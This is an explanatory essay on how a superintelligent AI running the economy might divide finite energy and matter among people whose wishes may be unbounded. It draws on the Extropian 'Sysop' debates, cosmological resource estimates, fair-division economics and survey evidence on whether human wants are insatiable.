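# Dividing finite resources among unlimited human wishes in a superintelligent economy

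## What is the problem, and what must one know to follow it?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. If such an AI ran or steered the economy, it would have far more energy and material than humanity has now, but still a finite amount. Some human wishes may have no upper limit. The AI would therefore sometimes have to refuse people all or part of what they wanted, and it would need a way to decide whom to refuse and how much. Welfare economists, political philosophers and the mathematicians who study fair division have long worked on versions of this problem, and people who write about AI took it up around 2000.

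Suppose an AI can build almost anything, and two people, Mira and Tomas, each ask it for the whole output of the same star. Mira wants the energy for a search for mathematical proofs that never finishes. Tomas wants to run a simulated world and keep making it larger. The AI knows how to build both machines, but the star gives off a limited amount of energy each second, and energy used by one machine can't be used by the other. The AI could split the output equally, give all of it to whoever would benefit more, auction it, draw lots, or save it for people not yet born. Leaving the star alone is also a choice, and it would refuse both requests.

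A more capable AI would get more proofs and more simulated world out of each joule. That might settle the dispute if either person's wish had a limit. If neither does, both people will be better off but will still disagree about how to divide the energy.

### Needs, wants, wishes and claims

People mix up four words when they argue about how to divide resources: need, want, wish and claim. A need is something a person suffers serious harm without, such as food, shelter or treatment for an illness. A want is whatever a person would choose if it were on offer. Many wants are satiable, meaning that a finite amount satisfies them completely, as two pairs of reading glasses may satisfy someone for years. A wish, the looser term, is whatever a person would ask for if nobody mentioned the price. Some wishes are unbounded, meaning that more resources would always fulfil them further. A claim is a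 reason why others ought to let a person have something, for example that she paid for it, that someone promised it to her, or that everybody is due an equal share.

An AI that can build almost anything could meet Mira's and Tomas's bodily needs with a negligible fraction of a star's energy. Their wishes for the star, however, are unbounded. The dispute is over whether either of them also has a claim to it, which the strength of their wishes doesn't settle. For example, an heir can have a claim to a house she doesn't want to live in, while a neighbour who badly wants it has none.

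### Why abundance does not by itself end scarcity

Economists call a resource scarce when using it for one purpose means giving up another use that someone wants. The best use given up is the opportunity cost. A rare thing is not always scarce in this sense. For example, a poisonous mushroom that grows in a single valley is not scarce if nobody wants it, while air, which is nearly everywhere, becomes scarce inside a damaged submarine.

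Writers about the future often apply a different test. In a Usenet post, *Post-scarcity Economies and the societies that result*, Altarriba (2002) called an economy post-scarcity when resources exceed demand by so much that their availability is "effectively infinite". The two tests agree if every want can be fully satisfied. Suppose ten billion people want bread and the AI can bake enough for a hundred billion. Baking one more loaf then deprives nobody of anything they care about. But if the same energy could run Mira's proof search a little longer, the loaf has a tiny opportunity cost again. A single unbounded wish therefore makes all energy scarce, including the energy used to make things everyone already has plenty of.

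Economic models of advanced AI can give the impression that scarcity disappears, and it is worth seeing what they claim. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, traces how the scarce factor of production has moved over time, from land before the Industrial Revolution to human labour after it. He then considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level, and with robots to match. Output in his simple model is

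Y = A · F(K, L + M)

where A is technology, K is capital, L is human labour and M is machines that can replace labour one for one. An economy can keep producing more of both K and M, so no fixed input holds back growth. That is a statement about growth over time. At any given moment K, L and M are finite, Y is a finite quantity, and a unit of Y that goes to Mira does not go to Tomas. The equation also has no term for land or energy, and energy is what the two of them are arguing about.

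### The economist's vocabulary

Suppose the star yields 100 units of energy a day. A person's **utility function** assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Let Mira's be √x, where x is the number of units she gets. Then 0 units give her a utility of 0, 25 units give 5, and all 100 give 10.

**Marginal utility** is the utility that one more unit adds. Mira's first unit adds 1, her second about 0.41 and her hundredth about 0.05. Her marginal utility keeps falling but never reaches zero, and her total utility, √x, grows without limit, so falling marginal utility does not make a wish satiable. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) raises the possibility that diminishing returns from material resources would leave advanced societies and AIs with no incentive to colonise entire galaxies. That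 follows if the benefit of another star drops below the effort of getting it. For someone like Mira, whose AI fetches stars with almost no effort on her part, the benefit might never drop that far.

A utility function is **ordinal** when only the order of its numbers matters. √x, x and x² all rank shares the same way, since each puts 26 units above 25. A utility function is **cardinal** when the sizes of the gaps between its numbers also matter, and economists usually infer those gaps from choices about gambles. If Mira is indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss between nothing and 100, then 25 units lie halfway up her scale. That fits √x, because 5 is half of 10, and it rules out x and x². Shifting or stretching the whole scale, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, would not change any of her choices.

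The freedom to stretch a utility function causes trouble when an AI has to compare two people. An **interpersonal comparison** is a judgement that one person gains more or less than another from a resource, for example that ten more units would do more for Tomas than for Mira. If Tomas's utility function is also √x, an AI that maximises the sum of their utilities gives each of them 50 units. If his is written as 2√x instead, he makes exactly the same choices, including those between gambles, but the sum is now highest when he gets 80 units and Mira gets 20. The AI can't work out from either person's choices which number to put in front of the root, so it would have to take that number from elsewhere, perhaps from brain measurements, a convention or a moral judgement.

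Economists also have standards that don't require this comparison. An allocation is **Pareto efficient** when nobody can gain without someone else losing. Giving Tomas all 100 units is efficient because any unit for Mira would have to come from him, but giving them 40 each and wasting 20 is not. An allocation is **envy-free** when nobody would rather have another person's share, as with 50 units each. Shares can differ and still be envy-free. If Mira prefers the star's output over the next billion years and Tomas prefers its output over the billion after that, each can take the period they prefer and neither will want to swap.

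Each of these standards allows outcomes that almost nobody would accept. For example, it is efficient for Tomas to take everything, and it is envy-free to waste the entire star, since both people get nothing.

An **allocation rule** is a procedure that takes people's preferences and the available resources and determines who gets what. For example, "halve whatever there is" ignores preferences, while "maximise the sum of utilities" depends heavily on them.

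### Three questions to keep apart

People who disagree about what the AI should do with the star may be disagreeing about quite different things.

They may disagree about what people want. The AI could judge what Tomas wants by what he asks for today, how he behaves, or what he would ask for after a century of reflection. If he would be content with 10 units after that reflection, Mira can have the other 90 and no conflict remains.

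They may agree on that and still disagree about how the rule combines people's wants. Given the same wishes from Mira and Tomas, one rule might split the star equally, another might give all of it to the winner of a lottery, and a third might give most of it to whoever gains more from it.

Or they may disagree about who counts as a person. Suppose that, before the AI divides the star, Tomas makes a digital copy of himself, with all his memories and the same wish. If the copy counts, an equal split gives Mira 33 units instead of 50, though neither her wish nor the rule has changed. Some have even doubted that there will be separate people to count. In December 2001, *Re: Sysop yet again*, a message on the futurist mailing list SL4, listed "that we remain individuals" among the things others were taking for granted.

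### The Sysop discussion of 2001 and 2002

The "Sysop" in that message is a ruling AI, named after the system operator of a computer network. The idea circulated among the Extropians. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes them as an online group of techno-optimist, transhumanist libertarians active in the 1990s. Members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later worked on AI safety at the Singularity Institute, and Wei Dai, a cryptographer. *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, a message of March 2000, argues that if a thousand people each try to become a superhuman power and then fight each other, each has a 0.1% chance of winning, so the only course with a real chance of working is to create a "trusted Sysop Mind".

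Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined the Sysop as a superintelligent AI that provides an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. It does what the inhabitants ask, within rules, and refuses requests to use more than "your share" of the Solar System's resources. Everyone alive could "presumably" either stay on Old Earth or upload, which means moving their minds into computers, and receive "a six-billionth share of the Solar System". The world had about six billion people at the time, so this was an equal share. The passage contains no argument for dividing equally.

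He did see some of the difficulties. If the AI divided the Solar System afresh each time a new mind came into being, people could copy themselves into poverty almost at once. In a footnote he suggested dividing the mass once, counting only the humans existing at the time, then tracking property rights and requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to give that citizen a minimum amount of resources. He also remarked that it would seem fair to leave Earth to those who stay, provided they are at least as large a fraction of humanity as Earth is of the Solar System's mass. That fraction is about three millionths, so some 18,000 people would have been enough.

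This is speculation, not a worked-out proposal. Yudkowsky held that the programmers would not decide even whether there should be a Sysop, since that depended on facts they might not know. He also allowed that all his speculations could be fundamentally wrong. In an August 2001 message, *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, Sandberg objected that the Sysop is "simple to state" but hides enormous complexity inside the system. The phrase "your share" is a good example of this hidden complexity, though he may not have had it in mind.

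In May 2002 a thread on the Extropians' mailing list, *Post Singularity Earth*, discussed the world after the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, including how abundant resources would be. Bradbury (2002), in *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, quoted Lee Corbin's comparison with an oil tycoon who hears that a reservation still holds 1% of the country's known oil reserves and can then think only about how to get at it. Bradbury replied by calculating how much material each of ten billion people would get from 1% of the Earth. (His answer was off by a factor of a hundred; the correct figure is about six billion tonnes.) Corbin's point holds whatever the figure, because the tycoon wants more, and a large remainder gives him a better reason to want it.

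In a message of 16 May 2002, Dai argued that trade could continue, because somebody with iron who wants carbon might still prefer to swap with somebody in the opposite position rather than transmute the elements. Atkins, replying on 18 May 2002, thought this was a nineteenth-century view. With super-abundance, she wrote, much of what people want property rights for would be "passe", and the two parties could simply cooperate. She may well be right about markets, but cooperation is another way of settling who gets the iron, and it leaves open what happens when two people want it and neither has anything the other needs.

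Dai also raised the allocation question directly. In a message of 18 May 2002, Leitl quoted him suggesting to the list that "We could talk about how a Sysop should allocate resources among its 'users'". This was one of several topics Dai suggested, and neither Leitl nor Yudkowsky addressed it in their replies. Leitl recommended that Dai first estimate what running a Sysop would require, and Yudkowsky replied the same day demanding numbers.

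In his reply of 20 May 2002, Leitl wrote that a mature civilisation uses every atom and every joule, so there are "no spare resources, period". He estimated that an AI that had to watch everyone and predict the consequences of their actions could hardly consume much less than 90% of the total. He called the estimate off-the-cuff, and it rests on his assumption that the AI must model the entire world. Yudkowsky rejected that assumption later that day but was willing to grant the number. He thought that if citizens had 10^51 bytes of computing capacity instead of 10^52, the loss would feel "more like 2% overhead than 90% overhead", and that nobody would notice it in optimistic scenarios, where resources grow faster than "any reasonable demand".

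Whether that is true depends on marginal utility. The 2% makes sense if the value of computing capacity rises with its logarithm, which falls from 52 to 51. Someone whose project grows in direct proportion to its computing power would lose nine tenths of the project. "Reasonable demand" also implies a limit on wishes, or at least on those an AI ought to take seriously.

The same message defends "persistent private property" as part of the case for a Sysop, because people whose holdings are secure need not race to use up resources before others do. Yudkowsky added that the AI could easily detect a violation of someone's will, because it would involve tampering with that person's property. Both points are plausible, but they assume that everyone already owns something. They are reasons to protect existing shares and don't help decide how large each share should be.

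The Extropians had argued about a single solar system, but when people took up the question again in 2025 and 2026, they disputed who would own galaxies.

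## How much would there be to share, and what would stay scarce?

An AI that used only the sunlight reaching Earth could share out up to 10,000 times as much energy as humanity uses now. The rest of the Sun's output would add vastly more, and other galaxies more again, though the total would still be finite. Energy is a convenient measure of resources because people need it to make or run almost anything. Only to give a sense of scale, the figures below divide it equally among the about 8.2 billion people now alive. Whether the AI ought to divide it equally is a separate question.

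### From one planet to 20 billion galaxies

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, counting the energy that power stations and engines lose as heat. That is about 2,400 watts per person, roughly as much as an electric kettle running day and night. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives a lower figure of 12 trillion, but the difference hardly matters when the next step up is thousands of times larger.

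Earth intercepts about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 24 million watts per person. Capturing all of it would leave the planet dark, so a realistic share is smaller. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the researcher Carl Shulman supposed that people harvest 5 or 10% of it, which gives each person about a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100. If machines were as efficient as biology, a million watts per person would power AI labour equal to 50,000 human brains, or 10,000 human-sized robots.

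The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, some two billion times what Earth receives. An equal share for each person would be about 4.6 × 10^16 watts, which is 2,300 times the power all of humanity uses today and about a quarter of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation might collect that energy. Robots on Mercury would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to launch rock and metal into orbit around the Sun. There they would turn the material into mirrors, which would beam energy back to Mercury to speed up the mining. Even if it took five years to turn mined material into a working collector, the planet would be gone in about 31 years, most of it in the last four. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the sunlight would become useful energy, which cuts each person's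 share to about 1.5 × 10^16 watts. This is a sketch of what known physics allows, and nobody has built any part of it.

Beyond the Sun, the figures are Ord's estimates of starlight:

| Source | Total power (watts) | Equal share (watts) | What the share amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present human use | 2 × 10^13 | 2,400 | an electric kettle |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^7 | 10,000 times today's average |
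| The Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^16 | 2,300 times all present human use |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 4.9 × 10^27 | the light of 13 Suns |
| All galaxies still within reach | 4 × 10^46 | 4.9 × 10^36 | an eighth of the Milky Way's light |

Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, or 2.4 per person. Most are much smaller than the Milky Way, so 2.4 of them give little light by comparison.

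That count assumes travel at the speed of light, and spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg, who counted only bright galaxies, found 4.13 billion within reach of probes launched at 99% of light speed (one for every two people), 762 million at 80% (one for every eleven) and 116 million at 50% (one for every seventy). Their probes coast and gradually lose speed as space expands. Ord points out that a craft that kept accelerating could maintain its speed. At half the speed of light, it would get about twice as far as a coasting probe and reach roughly eight times as many galaxies.

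The energy needed to send probes to every galaxy in range depends on how small engineers can make a machine that builds copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that if the machinery that arrives weighs 30 grams, the launches would take only six hours of the Sun's output, a trivial amount. If it weighs 500 tonnes, their upper limit, the launches would take up to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which would seriously reduce everyone's share.

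Matter can also yield more energy than stars release as light. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can give up 5.7% of its mass. But 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or thin gas between the galaxies. The totals for distant galaxies could therefore be wrong by large factors.

### How soon growth would meet the ceiling

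The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's full output. That would take about 44 years at one doubling a year, or about 1,000 years at 3% annual growth. Starting from Ord's lower figure for present use adds only one doubling.

Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors would multiply faster than a doubling every year. They would have to double about every seven months to grow from one square kilometre of panels to a complete swarm in 31 years.

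Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, reports a similar calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would increase tenfold each century and reach the Sun's output within 1,350 years and the galaxy's within 2,500. Fusion power couldn't sustain this growth, because the reactors would eventually have to produce more power than the Sun. Vinding points out that we couldn't use the whole galaxy's output within 2,500 years anyway, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across.

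Once an economy has used up its own star, the speed of light limits how fast its resources can grow. It can expand by at most one light year per year, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of the time spent expanding. To double that volume, it has to expand for at least 26% longer than it already has. If stars were spread evenly, a civilisation that had been expanding for 1,000 years would need at least another 260 years to double its supply, and after a million years it would need at least another 260,000.

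An economy can still grow by getting more out of each joule. Vinding cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated the most computing a one-kilogram machine could physically do. Computers of the time fell short by forty orders of magnitude, a gap that would close in about 250 years if performance kept doubling every two years. Vinding also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who considered a world economy that doubles every 15 years. After 3,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy worth one person's living today. Hanson's argument is less conclusive than the energy argument because it limits what people find valuable, not only what they use, but it is hard to see how an atom could support that much.

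Growth matters for sharing because it lets an AI put off disputes. Suppose Mira and Tomas, who both wanted the whole of one star, live in an economy that doubles every year. The AI can give Mira everything available now and give Tomas the same amount out of next year's increase, while Mira keeps hers. Once growth has nearly stopped, Tomas can get more only if Mira or somebody else gets less.

### Why the total is finite

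The total we could reach is finite because space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. In a universe that stood still, a traveller limited by the speed of light could visit any number of galaxies, given enough time. But the gap between us and galaxies that are far enough away grows too fast for even light to close. Ord puts the boundary at 16.5 billion light years. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can observe lie inside it. According to a chapter of the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it.

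The region we can reach is shrinking slowly. Ord estimates that about three galaxies move out of reach each year, and that a million years of delay would reduce the reachable volume by only one part in 5,000. An AI would therefore have ample time to settle who gets what before sending anything out. After about 150 billion years, however, only the Milky Way and its 54 closest companions would still be within reach.

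Many of the galaxies would also be useless to anyone who stayed on Earth. A craft that travels more than about 8.2 billion light years away can never return or send a signal back. About 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance, or one for every four people. If Tomas wants his simulated world to be a single connected place, it could use at most those 2 billion.

Computation has a limit of its own. By Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information takes at least

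E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and cooling a computer below that costs energy. At 2.7 degrees, one person's equal share of the Sun could erase at most about 2 × 10^39 bits a second. That is an enormous number, but Mira's search for proofs never finishes, so she would still have a use for more.

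Mira could also wait for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic suggested that an advanced civilisation might lie dormant until then, because the energy needed for a computation falls in proportion to the temperature. Ord calculates that after 500 billion years the same energy could erase a trillion times as many bits. The gain stops after about 1.4 trillion years, when the temperature levels off at around 10^-30 degrees. Ord adds that hardware might not work in such cold and that other researchers dispute whether waiting helps at all.

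These limits all rest on current physics, but some are much more secure than others. The speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics are about as well tested as anything in science. The future of the universe's expansion is less certain, because it depends on dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the expansion accelerate. What matters is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, called w. In the standard model w is exactly −1, and when Ord wrote, measurements put it within about 10% of that. If w is anywhere from −1 to −1/3, the number of reachable galaxies is finite. Above −1/3 there would be no such limit, and below −1 the expansion would eventually tear apart even atoms.

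Even if w turned out to be above −1/3, Ord thinks the resources might still be finite in practice, because most matter may decay before anyone reaches it and other civilisations would probably claim the rest. He allows that a civilisation might still get an infinite amount of computation from a finite supply of energy by working ever more slowly. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, were more pessimistic. They found eternal life implausible in any universe, though they left open some exotic escapes, such as sending information into a newly formed "baby" universe. In all these scenarios, the AI would still have only a finite amount to hand out on any particular day.

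### What more production cannot supply

Korinek's simple production equation leaves out land and energy, but he discusses both later in the same paper. He counts a good as scarce whenever its price is above zero, and he expects computers and robots to become very cheap but never free. But he doesn't argue that human wants are unlimited, and if they are limited, some prices could in principle fall to zero.

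Korinek's point about relative prices is stronger. Everything can't become cheap compared with everything else, even though some writers in Silicon Valley predict that advanced AI will make everything cheap. If a robot once cost as much as a house and now costs as much as a chair, a house now costs many robots. He therefore divides goods by whether an economy can make more of what goes into them. It can make more chips and robots, but not more land on Earth or, in the end, more matter or energy.

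Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so an equal share is 1.8 hectares per person, including Antarctica and the deserts. An AI with the Sun's energy output could construct taller buildings, and habitats in space with far more room than that. It could probably give people plenty of space, but this wouldn't help those who want to live on a particular stretch of coast or where their grandparents are buried.

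Originals are an even clearer case. Korinek's example is the *Mona Lisa*. People value the original even though it can be copied almost perfectly. If everyone took an equal turn alone with the painting, each person would get about four thousandths of a second a year. Korinek thinks people care about originality partly because it confers status. That would make an original partly a positional good, meaning its value to its owner depends on others having less of it.

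Some experimental evidence supports this. Fortune (2026) describes a study by the economists Alex Imas and Kristof Madarasz in which people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for an identical good once they learned that a random group of others would be unable to buy it. In follow-up work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, the premium shrank sharply when AI had helped make the product, apparently because people assumed that AI could always make another. An AI could make any number of copies, but each one would reduce the exclusivity those buyers were paying for. The experiments tested present-day shoppers, and people who grew up surrounded by AI-made goods might feel differently.

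Korinek also describes scarcity that comes only from the law. A patent can make a medicine expensive even when another dose costs almost nothing to produce. An AI that ran the economy could end this scarcity by changing the law, though it would need another way to reward inventors if it still depended on them.

Human attention is different, because neither a rule nor a share of the Sun can create more of it. A person can't receive more than 24 hours of someone else's company in a day, and across the whole population, people can't receive more hours of individual attention than others give.

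### Would people still work for one another?

How much this shortage matters depends on whether people would still want human services when machines offered better ones. Korinek lists several reasons they might. People may want a therapist who has felt pain, or a footballer whose limits resemble their own, and many religions require a human to perform certain rites. He also thinks humans may have to judge whether AI systems are acting on human values. But he expects most of this demand to fade as machines improve and younger people grow used to them.

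Shulman goes further in the interview with Wiblin, using the example of a nanny, a job many people think a robot could never do. A robot nanny could be awake at all hours, draw on experience with millions of children and never lose its temper. He also observed that if incomes are roughly equal, someone who buys an hour of care has to work about an hour to pay for it. Few parents would look after a stranger's child all day so that a stranger could give their own child worse care than a robot would. This argument is strong for one-to-one care but weaker for a concert, where one pianist can play to thousands of people at once.

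In 2026 Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, and Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, discussed how large this human part of the economy could be. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts a growing "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them. He argues that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will have more money left for things machines can't supply, and workers will move into providing them, much as 40% of the American workforce once moved from farms into factories and offices.

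Trammell agrees that such goods exist, and calls them "human-intrinsic" in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* A concert, for example, only counts as one if people perform it, however well a robot plays. So he thinks it is too quick to conclude that robots will earn more than people just because they can do every job and outnumber us. But he argues that labour's share of income has stayed high mainly because production needed workers, and that fully capable robots would remove that need.

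The two men discussed this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2026, where Patel raised the main objection. People would spend part of their income on human baristas and ballerinas and part on goods from automated factories. The factories would buy machines and materials from one another and would never pay extra for human-made coffee. Money would therefore keep leaving the human economy, and little would return.

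Suppose half of what people consume is human services. If consumption is 80% of the economy and the rest goes into building more machines, human services are 40% of the economy. If consumption falls to 10% because more of the economy goes into building machines, human services fall to 5%, even though people's tastes haven't changed.

Imas declined to make a forecast because he thinks economists are bad at them. He pointed to David Ricardo, who feared around 1820 that machines would put everyone out of work. Machines did take over the jobs Ricardo knew, yet workers still receive around 60% of income, because people spent their savings on services that needed more workers. Imas said this doesn't prove the same will happen again. He thinks economists lack the data they need, above all on how people's spending shifts as prices and incomes change.

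Trammell replied that, in a sense, nothing has yet been completely automated, because even when no worker takes part in the last step, people helped to make the machines or materials earlier. If he is right, we can learn little from two centuries of steady wages about an economy in which no step needs a person.

Judging future demand by what rich people buy today, as Imas does in the discussion of his essay, has another problem. A reply on his site objects that people who get richer today choose among existing goods, whereas technology also creates new kinds of goods, which people may prefer to another human service. The reply also cites research by the economist Hubmer, who found that technology had lowered labour's share of income even though people had grown richer and commodities cheaper.

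On the evidence so far, Imas has a good case that human services will survive and a much weaker one that they will remain a large part of the economy. Their size matters because most people now get their share of what the economy produces through wages. If human services remain a large part of the economy, people can keep earning much of their share from one another, but if they shrink to a few percent, what most people receive will depend on what they already own and on the rule the AI applies. The AI could redirect starlight under any rule it chose, but it could provide an evening with a particular pianist only if she agreed to play.

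## Are human wishes really without limit?

When researchers ask people how much money they would need for an ideal life, most name a finite sum, but a minority ask for as much as they can get. Even a small minority matters, because one unlimited wish is enough to keep energy scarce. The answers also cover only what money can buy today, which doesn't include another thousand years of life or a larger mind. Wishes for those things may have no limit.

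### What economists assume, and why

Many introductory textbooks teach that human wants are unlimited. The social psychologist Paul Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie*, quotes one by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors: "Scarcity exists because people have unlimited wants in a world of limited resources." But limited wants can also cause scarcity. For example, twenty apples are too few for ten people who want only three each.

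The theory behind the textbooks also relies on a weaker assumption than unlimited wishes, called **local non-satiation**. It means that whatever bundle of goods a person has, and however small a change we allow, she would prefer some other bundle within that change. The better bundle need not contain more of everything. She might prefer slightly less coffee and slightly more sleep.

The economist Geoffrey Jehle (2002), in *Question about local non satiation*, explained that the assumption is meant to be as weak as possible while still guaranteeing that a consumer's best choice uses up her budget. Suppose Mira has $100 and the best bundle she can find costs $98. With $2 left over, she can afford any bundle close enough to that one. By assumption, one of those nearby bundles is better, so the $98 bundle wasn't the best. Economists use this result to prove that competitive markets lead to Pareto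 efficient allocations. Without it, some people might hold on to goods that do nothing for them and would help someone else.

People can always want more without wanting infinite amounts. Take someone whose utility is x/(x + 100), where x is the number of units she has. Every further unit raises her utility, so she always spends her whole budget, but her utility never reaches 1. A hundred units give her half of that limit, and 9,900 units give her 99%. At that point she would still accept more if it were free, but she would give up almost nothing to get it. Economists also can test the assumption that people always want more only against budgets that people really have. On a salary of $50,000, someone who would be completely content with $10 million behaves much like someone who would never be content.

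A journal editor who rejected a later article by Bain told him that "the number of economists seriously believing in literal non-satiation is very, very small". Bain concludes that textbook authors are lying to students. A kinder explanation is that they turned a convenient assumption about shopping into a claim about human nature.

### Wanting more than others have

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes divided needs into two classes. Absolute needs are those people feel whatever their neighbours have. Keynes thought growth might soon satisfy these, to the point where people would rather put their energy into something other than getting richer. Relative needs are those people feel only if satisfying the need lifts them above others. Keynes thought these might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living.

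Keynes expected living standards in progressive countries to rise four- to eightfold in a hundred years, which is roughly what has happened in Britain and the United States. He also suggested that a fifteen-hour week might be enough work for most people, but working hours have not fallen that far. Relative needs may be part of the reason, though people also want things that didn't exist in 1930.

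The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Tyssedal (2025) points out in *What is a positional good* that Hirsch never defined the term clearly, and reconstructs it as covering scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality. Old Master paintings and natural landscapes qualify because their supply is physically limited. Status symbols qualify because they lose their appeal as more people own them. Undiscovered tourist destinations qualify because crowds spoil them, even for visitors who don't care about status.

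Only the status symbols are positional in the stricter sense that their value depends on others having less. Someone could enjoy an empty valley just as much if everyone else had one too.

Hirsch described several ways people compete for these goods. They may crowd in until the good is worth less to everyone, or bid up its price until only the richest can afford it. When they compete for leading jobs, they spend more and more years on qualifications while the number of jobs stays almost the same. Hirsch called such competition zero-sum, meaning one person's gain is another's loss. Tyssedal notes that this is only roughly true when supply can grow a little, and that Hirsch worried mainly that the competition wastes effort and leaves people worse off overall.

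Some wishes conflict no matter how much an AI produces. Suppose Mira and Tomas each want to own more of a star than the other does. If Mira gets m units and Tomas gets t, her wish requires m > t and his requires t > m. Both conditions cannot be met, however many stars are added, and equal shares meet neither.

If Mira and Tomas each wanted only to have no less than the other, equal shares would satisfy both. They could also both come first if Mira cared about having the longest proof and Tomas about having the largest simulated world. An AI could encourage this by creating many separate contests, but it couldn't help two people set on winning the same one.

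Tomas can satisfy his wish for rank with just one unit more than Mira has, as long as she doesn't want to be ahead too. If she does, each has a reason to add to their holdings whenever the other does, and they may put everything they have into the contest without either gaining a lasting lead.

### How much money people say they want

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) surveyed 7,860 people on six continents. They asked each person to imagine an absolutely ideal life, realistic or not, and then to choose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The prizes rose tenfold from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

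*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (Bain, 2022) used lotteries because people who had to imagine earning the money might ask for less, given the long hours, risky investments or crimes it could take. The researchers also told participants that every lottery had the same odds, so nobody had a reason to choose a smaller prize for a better chance of winning.

Fewer than a quarter of participants chose $100 billion. The share ranged from 8% to 39% across countries, with Indonesia near the top and Britain below 20%. In 86% of the countries, a majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia a majority chose $1 million or less. Younger people and city dwellers chose the top prize more often, as did people in countries that emphasize group life more and accept larger differences in power. Gender, education and socioeconomic status made no meaningful difference.

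These answers are good evidence that unlimited wants are not universal, but only a rough measure of how much any one person wants. Someone who chose $100 billion may have had a limit of $20 billion, since there was no prize between $10 billion and $100 billion. Someone who chose $1 million passed up money she could have given away. Perhaps she took the question to be about her own comfort, or thought it greedy to ask for more. The money was also imaginary, so people gave up nothing real by choosing a smaller prize.

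These sums are tiny compared with what a superintelligence might have to share out. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $10 million buys as much energy as one person's equal share of the Sun's output would deliver in eight thousandths of a second. The top prize, $100 billion, buys about 80 seconds' worth. An AI could therefore give most people what they asked for many times over, so far as energy can provide it. We can't tell from the survey whether the people who asked for $100 billion would be satisfied with that amount.

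The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the economist Richard Easterlin. He used an American survey from 1975 to 1991 that listed ten desirable goods, such as a second car and a vacation home, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. He concluded that wants rise as fast as incomes, so people go on wanting about two more goods than they have.

In *Are people's economic wants insatiable*, Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed the same survey using all 11,865 respondents, whereas Easterlin had relied on selected groups. People with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and a substantial proportion had none. This undermines Easterlin's conclusion but doesn't prove the opposite, because someone who owns all ten goods may still want others.

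The survey also asked broader questions, which avoid this problem. Only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money, and about half wanted a job that paid much more than average. Bain adds that wanting wealth became more common between the 1970s and the 1990s. If so, people's wants depend partly on the society they live in, and a society run by a superintelligence could change them again.

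### Does more money keep making people happier?

Another way to look for a limit is to ask whether happiness stops rising with income at some point. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers then investigated together why the two results differed, in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023).

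They re-examined Killingsworth's data from 33,391 employed American adults. A smartphone app had asked each participant "How do you feel right now?", typically three times a day for several weeks, with answers on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same increase in happiness.

The average hid differences between people. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose until household income reached about $100,000 and then hardly at all. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may be unable to relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement and depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. The 2010 study missed this because it used yes-or-no questions. Most people gave the happiest possible answers, so the questions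 could identify unhappy people but couldn't distinguish happy people from very happy ones.

Even the plateau among unhappy people is uncertain. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the new data. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a straight line fitted about as well as a bent one.

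The relationship between income and happiness is weak, whatever its shape. The median person in a household on $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person in a household on $15,000, or about 1.2 points for each doubling of income. The data compare different people at different incomes, so they can't show that the money caused the difference.

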